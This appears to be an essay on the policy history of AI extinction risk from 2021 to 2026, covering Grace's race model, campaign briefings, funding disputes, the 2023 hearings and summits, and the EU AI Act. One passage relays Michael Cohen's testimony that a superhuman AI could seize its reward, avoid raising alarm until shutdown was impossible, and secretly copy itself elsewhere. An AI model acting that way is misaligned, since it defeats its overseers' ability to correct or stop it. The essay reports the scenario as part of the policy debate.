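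Britain's government published its National AI Strategy, which mostly concerned skills, investment and growth, in September 2021. In a statement that was new for a major government, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI with goals that differ from what people want. They promised to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments and to monitor AI progress more precisely, but they did not promise any rule or limit.

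Three months earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for better tracking of AI progress. Its founders made the request in *Future Proof*, a report they wrote with Toby Ord, who had co-written the British chapter of 2014. The resemblance suggests that the think tank had some effect, but the evidence is weak because several other groups were asking for similar things, and in 2016 MPs had proposed a standing commission with a similar job.

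### Whether to approach governments at all

Some of the people most worried about AI thought it was safer not to involve governments. They feared that officials might start an AI race, lock in bad rules too early, or discredit the subject.

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) gave the first worry its theoretical basis. It listed a race in which companies or states cut corners on safety to be first as one of the routes to catastrophe. By that reasoning a warning can backfire, because an official who learns that AI may be the most powerful technology in history may decide that his own country has to build it first. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned the same year that even talk of a race was dangerous, because it could persuade governments to race.

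The second worry appears in Open Philanthropy's own account of the CSET grant. In 2019, the foundation thought heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be premature and harmful, and it listed the chance that CSET would attract such involvement among the risks of the grant. Critics later accused the foundation of pushing for regulation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expressed the third worry. He expected that an attempt to slow research through regulation would fail, because politicians and voters like jobs and cures for diseases. He also expected the attempt to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

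In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the California research group AI Impacts, quoted Byrnes and argued against all of this. She was only tentatively in favour of slowing AI down, but she complained that people who had set out to design a benevolent superintelligence dismissed talking to regulators as too ambitious.

She answered the worry about a race with a simple game. Two sides each have ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. There is also a probability *p* that building destroys the wealth of both. One side's expected result is then:

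| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 50% | *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If AI is safe, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. If AI is certain to destroy everything, neither side has a reason to build. If the probability of destruction is 50%, each side does best by copying the other. A side that builds alone expects a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is that probability. This falls below zero once *p* passes 45%, so if both sides are holding back, neither has a reason to start.

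Grace said she had made up the numbers, and the result depends heavily on them. She also cited a survey she had run in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, though only about one in six of the researchers invited had replied. With the numbers in the table, building is always the better choice at a 10% risk. But extinction is surely worse than losing to a rival. If extinction costs *L* units instead of ten, a side that builds alone expects 9 − (10 + *L*)*p*. At a 10% risk, that is negative once *L* exceeds 80, so holding back together makes sense if extinction is more than eight times as bad as defeat.

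In the game, a side has less reason to hold back alone. If its rival is sure to build, it does better by building too at any risk below 90%, however bad extinction would be, because the rival's system brings the danger anyway. Grace built a more elaborate model in which one side's safety research also makes the other side's AI safer. In one of her examples, with only a 7% chance of doom and a rival that ignores safety completely, the best policy was still to put everything into safety. She found that small changes to the assumptions changed the answer.

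Officials' beliefs about *p* therefore matter as much as their beliefs about AI's power. A government that hears only that AI is powerful sees only the first column of the table. The national security commission had come close to that view on its own, through defence, so silence from people worried about safety would not have prevented it and would have left officials with half of the message. This seems a good reason to think the first worry was mistaken, at least in Washington.

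The institutes may still have added to the competition. One of CSET's main goals was to track technology in countries of interest to American officials, and several of its founders were China or military specialists. Buchanan later helped design the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China. Supporters of those limits can argue that they slow a rival and leave more time to work on safety, but someone who feared a race in 2018 could fairly reply that the new institutes had contributed to one.

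Grace was less convincing about bad rules. She argued that regulators' ignorance is no obstacle if the aim is to slow a field down, since clumsy rules do that every day. She was right about slowing, but most other aims require better rules. A test for dangerous capabilities has to measure the right ones, and a clumsy rule could also hold up safety research. In one of her own examples, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but it also shows why people fear such restrictions.

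### What happened when campaigners asked

The third worry, about ridicule, is the easiest to test. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, decided to tell British lawmakers directly that AI could cause human extinction, although people had told the group that no lawmaker would sign such a strongly worded statement. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. One in three publicly backed the campaign, acknowledging the concern about extinction and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems.

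Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and had 112 supporters by February 2026. He also criticised allies who had warned ControlAI of "downside risks" and told it to talk about current issues instead. By March, ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

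These figures come from the campaign itself, lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more open to its message than their colleagues, and signing requires little of them. One reader of the *Spectre* essay objected that 35 MPs' signatures were not good evidence that the approach worked, and that it would be better evidence if many of those briefed had made an AI takeover one of their core issues. The signatures are indeed not good evidence of influence, but dozens of lawmakers signed, contrary to the prediction that they never would.

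The result is weaker evidence about 2018. García Martínez explains that an advocate who just asserts that AI could kill everyone is asked "How so?" and bears the whole burden of proof. She instead opens with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories, which includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No such statement existed when Dafoe wrote his agenda. Waiting for better-known people to speak first may have been sensible then, even though the fear of ridicule was out of date by 2025.

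A message that works in a lawmaker's office may fail with the public. In a randomised trial in March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction moved them least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The two findings can both be true, because the people in the trial had no list of signatories and no adviser to answer their questions.

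### The dispute over money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young), and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

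Critics objected that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would bind technology companies. They also pointed to the funder's commercial ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few large firms able to comply with it. Her argument about who would gain is plausible, but it doesn't show that the fellows had the companies' interests in mind, or that licensing would fail to reduce the risk.

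Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had worked as consultants to the foundation when they began the fellowship, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows, as The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* relays.

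Some effective altruists had a different complaint. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the movement's forum, cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because it could reduce their influence. If she is right, funders favoured quiet expertise over public campaigns for restriction, which is quite different from the conspiracy to regulate that other critics described.

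Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially for the section requiring developers of powerful models to report to the government. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also quotes him as saying that RAND's purpose was to research critical topics and share the results.

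Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024, asking RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order. He noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic. Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order, but Anthropic later said he had stepped down in December 2023. Cruz also pointed out that all six of Alstott's recommendations to the Senate appeared in the order six weeks later.

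Parts of the letter are unfair. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune, and he made the AI order part of a wider accusation of censorship. But his question about RAND's role and his concern about Matheny's seat at Anthropic were reasonable. The public has an interest in knowing who drafts a presidential order and whether any of the drafters also helps oversee a company that must obey it.

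The six matching recommendations prove less than Cruz implied. White House staff may have adopted RAND's ideas, or they may have already wanted the same things and asked RAND to help with the wording. Or Alstott may have been recommending to the Senate what he knew the White House was about to do. Distinguishing these possibilities would require drafts of the order and a record of what officials had planned before RAND's text arrived.

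Buchanan's case has the same gap. The Washington Examiner noted that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the chip controls he had helped to design. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The national security commission had already asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, so the general idea had support well beyond CSET, although Matheny also sat on that commission. The Washington Examiner also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Donors can shape a debate this way without instructing anyone, because they decide which of many sincere experts can afford to spend years in Washington.

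The technology industry uses the same methods with more money. Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than CSET's founding grant provided over five years. The comparison is rough because the $69 million includes lobbying on tax, antitrust and privacy as well as AI, but excludes what the companies spend on advertising, trade groups and think tanks. In 2024, Meta alone reported that it spent about $24 million on lobbying, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million, nearly seven times its 2023 total.

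Money from the technology industry has also funded government staff and think tanks. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of officials in the White House science office. Schmidt was investing heavily in AI companies at the time. Jacobin's *The "Moderate" Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reported that the board of the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to support lighter regulation, included a major donor with a stake in Nvidia. Anyone who thinks such ties discredit the case for regulating AI has to judge the case against it by the same standard.

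Disclosure helps with some of this. Chessen's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (2026), a RAND video from December 2026, lists donors whose gifts helped fund the work of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. It names seven, including Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which both draw on Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but gives no amounts. RAND adds that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Even if that is true, donors can still help decide whether a centre on AGI exists and how many people it employs.

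## 2023: Extinction warnings reach legislatures and heads of government

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose, at the end of November 2022. Within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Politicians who had never read a think-tank report on AI could now try the technology themselves. During 2023, people who thought AI might cause human extinction made their case to MPs, senators and heads of government.

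### January to May: the warnings

On 25 January 2023 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first hearing of its inquiry into AI governance. Tracey Crouch, an MP, asked Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, about the risks AI posed to people in everyday life. Cohen said superhuman AI posed a different class of risk, in that "it could kill everyone".

He explained this with an analogy to animal training. A trainer can teach a dog with treats as long as the dog can't get into the treat cupboard, but a bear in the woods would probably take the treats by force. Developers train AI in a broadly similar way, by giving it positive feedback when it does what they want. A system much cleverer than people could get more of that feedback by seizing control of it. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping control, leaving none for people.

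Cohen wanted rules for agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, not for all AI. He thought a system trained to imitate people would be no more likely to take over than the people it imitated. This distinction has since become less clear, because developers now take language models that learned by imitation and train them with rewards to complete long tasks.

Stephen Metcalfe, another MP, asked whether people could pull the plug. Cohen answered that a much smarter system would avoid raising alarm while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and changed the subject. But Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who gave evidence alongside Cohen, endorsed everything Cohen had said. In 2016 the committee's chair had brought up Musk's comparison of AI to a demon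 and a witness had reassured her, but this time the witnesses were more worried than the MPs.

In an interim report published in August, the MPs found that rapid development had made the debate about regulation less theoretical, according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023). They listed twelve challenges for governments, with existential risk last.

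In late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award.

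The 2016 commenters had mostly agreed that broad regulation was inadvisable, so a call for governments to halt frontier training was a large step. The call was also vague. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories demanded a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the companies to stop, because they were in a "race to the bottom".

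On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice that software had cloned from his speeches. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real.

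Altman suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). Gorrell's *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* reported that Altman agreed when Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. The law firm Pillsbury noted that at least four senators from both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to have existing regulators govern particular uses of AI.

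Altman's proposal was more specific than anything in the pause letter, and it came from the head of the leading company. The senators were thinking mostly of other dangers. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that nobody could misread that way. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. The statement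 was easy to sign because it contains no proposal, so a signatory could consistently oppose every AI bill that followed.

The statement was still useful to politicians, because they could now mention extinction without sounding eccentric. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September.

### July to November: promises, an order and a summit

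On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to protect new models' trained parameters from theft and to test the models before release, with outside help. The tests would cover biological and cyber risks, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. In 2016 officials hadn't taken loss of control seriously enough to ask for a test of self-copying. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises, and the promises about particular models covered only future ones more powerful than any then available.

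President Biden went further on 30 October with Executive Order 14110. Much of the order required federal agencies to write guidance or reports on subjects from civil rights to immigration. For frontier models, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report the training, the model's security and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

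Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a model in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. At 40% of that maximum, it would take about a month.

Officials chose training compute because a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A compute threshold also gives a definite answer to Mitchell's question about what counts as "more powerful". But compute is only a proxy for ability. As developers find more efficient methods, a model below a fixed threshold can match an older one above it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was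 aimed at the next generation of models.

The order required monitoring but gave no official the power to block a model. It was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rule.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their concerns included loss of control, a subject that governments had left to academics seven years earlier.

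The declaration did not bind anyone to specific actions. Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people didn't yet fully understand. He wanted governments to learn how to test the models first. The delegates also asked Bengio to lead a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes that week. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency, and Congress allotted it up to $10 million for its first year. Neither had a legal right to see companies' models, so both depended on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude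 3.5 Sonnet to test before its release in June 2024, and that August Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute. Both governments have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

The institutes employed people to watch for dangerous AI abilities, which the 2016 reports had only recommended. This seems the easiest to defend of everything governments did in 2023, and it cost little by the standards of public spending.

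### The closed forums, the roadmap and Seoul

Congress was slower. Chuck Schumer and his three Senate allies on AI, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine private "Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. They reported that more than 150 experts took part. The first forum brought Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg together with union and civil rights leaders. Everyone there agreed that government had an important role, but nobody had to specify what it was. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were advising senators in private, and Senator Josh Hawley likened the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

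The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, as well as Andrew Ng, who had made the remark about overpopulation on Mars, and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their level of concern varied greatly, but most agreed that the subject needed more research, including standard baselines for measuring risk.

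In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap for legislation. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, the figure the national security commission had proposed in 2021. On risk, they encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards. They asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what models can do, using proxies such as compute only where tests weren't good enough. They also asked the committees to work out when the law should require testing before release.

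The senators gave AGI one paragraph of recommendations, in the chapter on national security. They asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy based on the answers. These requests were sensible, but the nine forums were supposed to have helped answer those questions already. No law on frontier AI passed before that Congress ended.

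A week after the roadmap appeared, Britain and South Korea held a second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' G42, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, a commitment no company had made at the White House. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

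### Why 2023 and not 2016

Cohen's argument to the MPs was close to the one Bostrom had published in 2014, so a new argument doesn't explain the change. Kingdon's three streams explain more of it.

In 2016 officials had to imagine severe AI risk, but by 2023 they could type questions into a chatbot. Hawley told the May hearing that it couldn't have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen AI-generated fakes of himself, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.

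ChatGPT only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it together, but it did little visible harm and affected no particular place. It was more like an indicator, because it showed a jump in capability that people could check without expert help. It also undermined the 2016 forecast that general AI was decades away, which had been the main reason to postpone action. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

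More policy proposals were also available by 2023. Researchers had worked out tests for dangerous capabilities and reporting rules based on compute, and advisers in Washington could get them to an official within days.

In the politics stream, the heads of the leading AI companies said they wanted rules, which removed an obvious source of opposition. Senators in both parties regretted having acted too slowly on social media. Sunak, who was far behind in the polls, was looking for an issue on which Britain could lead after Brexit.

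In the later version of the theory that Signé describes, a proposal must pass through a second window before it becomes policy, which explains why so little of this became law. Biden and Sunak could act without a vote, but a bill had to pass both houses of Congress. On the day of Altman's testimony, AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Senator Dick Durbin admitted at the hearing that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down.

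### Black holes and missing evidence

One guest at the doomsday forum, Omaar, came from ITIF, the think tank that had given its "Luddite Award" to AI alarmists in 2016. Omaar (2023) compared fears of superintelligence in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider started in 2008 without doing so, and Omaar argued that halting physics research would have been misguided. She also objected to phrases such as Hogarth's "God-like AI", arguing that religious language polarises people and gets in the way of dealing with real risks.

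Aaron Bell, an MP, had made the same comparison in January. Cohen replied that closer study had eased academics' worries about CERN but not about AI. Physicists also had strong independent evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than it can produce. There is no comparable natural evidence about machines cleverer than people.

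Omaar's argument about evidence of danger was stronger. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) described how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 before its release for the ability to act autonomously. The testers found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. Nobody in 2023 could point to a system able to escape human control, and the case for extinction risk rested on reasoning about systems that didn't exist yet.

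Huw Price, the philosopher who had quoted I. J. Good to the White House in 2016, argued that officials still should not have ignored it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, which Price offered as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. The median AI researcher in the survey that Grace cited put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, at least 500,000 times higher. Even if the researchers overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be at least 500 times Price's limit.

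A critic can reply that this reasoning could be used to demand attention for any imaginable catastrophe. Price answers that people should listen when many leading experts are worried, and that their estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. This is a good argument for attention but a weaker one for restriction, since an unnecessary ban does far more harm than an unnecessary study.

Omaar herself concluded that policymakers would have to contend with the potential risks of AGI, since they couldn't know which experts were right. She proposed an institute modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would design tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response. The proposal is close to what Obama had described in 2016, and it is quite a change for a think tank that had mocked people for worrying. But if Cohen was right that a superhuman system would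 avoid raising alarm, an institute set up to detect AGI after somebody builds it might do so too late.

### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Other critics of the warnings wanted more regulation of AI companies. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. The letter had cited their influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the signatories had dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

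They also thought that such talk helped companies avoid responsibility, because people who think of an AI system as a mind with its own intentions may blame it for harm and forget who built it. Gebru and her colleagues wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, was most concerned about who took part in the discussions. Its director, Amba Kak, said of the July commitments that a closed-door discussion with companies resulting in voluntary safeguards wasn't enough. Vice-President Kamala Harris took up part of this objection in London the day before she attended the summit. She asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when he loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

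Part of the objection is the factual claim that attention to extinction takes attention away from everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public in three online experiments, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

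The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *P* |
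|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *P* means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction from what the objection predicts, though only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in study 2, whose *P* value was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If that fall held up, it would be a small but real distraction, but it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in all groups also stayed more convinced that AI could cause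 immediate harms than existential ones.

This is decent evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or deepfakes, but it is much weaker evidence about legislators. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, while a committee with one free afternoon or a minister with one bill has to choose between them. The experiments also measured answers given right after a few headlines, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage and lobbying.

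A better test would compare how legislatures divided their hearings, staff and budgets before and after 2023. The available evidence counts against the objection in Washington but gives it more support at Bletchley. Only one of the nine Insight Forums in Washington was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In 2024, under Biden's order, the White House told federal agencies to apply safeguards to AI that affects people's rights, or stop using it. At Bletchley, Sunak limited the summit to frontier AI, and more than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners complained that he had shut out the workers and communities that AI already affected.

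Nobody knows whether governments would have done more about present harms without the extinction warnings, or whether AI would just have got less attention. The two camps also wanted some of the same things. Gebru and her colleagues agreed with the pause letter on labelling synthetic media, and outside auditors can check a model for both bias and dangerous abilities. But when money or time is short, someone has to decide what the auditors check first, and the critics were right to ask who that would be.

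In early 2024, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The warnings may have had little effect on the public, as the Social Change Lab's trial suggested. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction.

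### Did the companies want to shut out rivals?

Altman's request for licensing made some people suspicious. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared the debate to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. Ng later accused large companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. The economist George Stigler had set out the general theory in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because a government can keep new competitors out.

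Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might gladly pay if the expense made the start-up give up.

Altman's answer was to focus oversight mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, as GeekWire reported, and to leave smaller open-source models alone. That would protect most start-ups, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a threat. A large rival such as Meta, which gave its models away, might not get a licence at all if the regulator considered open release too dangerous.

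If the companies wanted a barrier to entry, they would probably have kept asking for licences and supported them when politicians took up the idea. They would probably also have resisted laws that burdened only the largest developers. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would have supported at least some of those laws.

OpenAI's record fits the first prediction badly and the second rather well. While Altman was calling for regulation in 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its own as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead, although he had asked for something very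 like that two years earlier.

Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to California's 2024 bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a narrower state law on transparency. Musk, who by then owned an AI company, also supported the 2024 bill. The companies therefore had no single position, and any explanation based on one shared motive must be wrong about some of them.

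A commercial motive also cannot explain why Hinton, Bengio and Russell gave the same warnings, since none of them was selling a frontier model. The accusers had their own interests too; Andreessen's firm, for example, invests in AI companies that would have had to follow the rules he opposed.

The record looks more like what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken regulation instead of using it against rivals. A company gives up little by calling for rules in general, and it can fight each specific bill later. The two kinds of capture need opposite remedies. A legislature worried about barriers to entry should require fewer licenses and exempt more firms, but that would make things worse if companies are actually weakening the rules.

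## 2024–2026: The first binding laws, and whether to wait for evidence

Companies that broke the promises they made at the White House and in Seoul faced no penalty. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, was the first law to attach penalties to similar duties. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and ChatGPT made them urgent. California, New York and Illinois later passed their own laws.

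### The EU's rules for the largest models

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, and GPT-4 was probably above it.

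Providers of these models must test them, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Commission's list of risks includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, Elon Musk's company had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed any of it. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it does.

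The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. It can fine the model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million.

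Providers do not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so the Act addresses severe risk mostly through monitoring. The Commission can act on what it learns by restricting access to a model.

### California's veto and what followed

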